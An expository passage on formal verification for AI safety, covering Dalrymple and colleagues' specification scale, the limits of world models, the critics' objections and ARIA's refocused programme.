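An information-flow rule depends on where data came from, not on what the text means. It would release dangerous medical advice that a model composed entirely from public sources. It also couldn't stop a model from repeating a weapon recipe learned in training, because facts stored in the model's parameters aren't labeled.

Dalrymple and colleagues use a nearly identical case to show how hard specifications can be to write. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, a developer would need a very detailed world model, because the effect of advice depends on many facts about the recipient. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs from a black-box model. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

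One approach is to prove a simpler property that usually goes along with safety. For example, a hospital could require that its chatbot never state a dose above the maximum in an official table. The hospital can prove this if the chatbot fills in doses only through a program that uses the table. But the maximum may be too high for a patient with kidney disease, and the proof does not show that the chatbot recommended the right drug.

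Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7, where 7 would encode everything people might want in every context. A written policy interpreted by a black-box AI, which is how a judge model works, is at level 2. Hand-written formal rules for limited properties, such as the refund limit, are at level 3.

Another difficulty is that nobody can predict exactly what a person will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could specify a set of possible behaviours and the verifier could check all of them. This is reasonable for a self-driving car, which can keep its distance from pedestrians whatever they do. For a chatbot, it would mean proving that advice is harmless however the reader uses it, and few useful chemistry lessons would pass.

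### The dispute over feasibility

Critics doubt that the world models can be good enough. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal proofs work on fully specified systems of rules, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* likens what one proposal would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Its speaker supports using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't consider this a substitute for work on AI safety.

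Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee but keeps it from being overstated. Second, if an AI could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, that would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

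The last answer is the strongest, since a certified miss rate also depends on the assumption that future traffic will resemble the sample. But stating an assumption doesn't make it easier to satisfy. The second answer applies to AI systems that plan and act over long periods, and is of little help in judging whether a paragraph of advice will hurt its reader.

Dalrymple led an effort to put these ideas into practice at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped the part of the programme meant to develop machine-learning capabilities for this work because it expected ordinary AI models to gain many of them soon without its help. That reason does not imply that proofs are infeasible. The programme has since turned to tools for mathematical assurance, and ARIA expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics,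 where engineers can often write down exactly what a program or chip must do.
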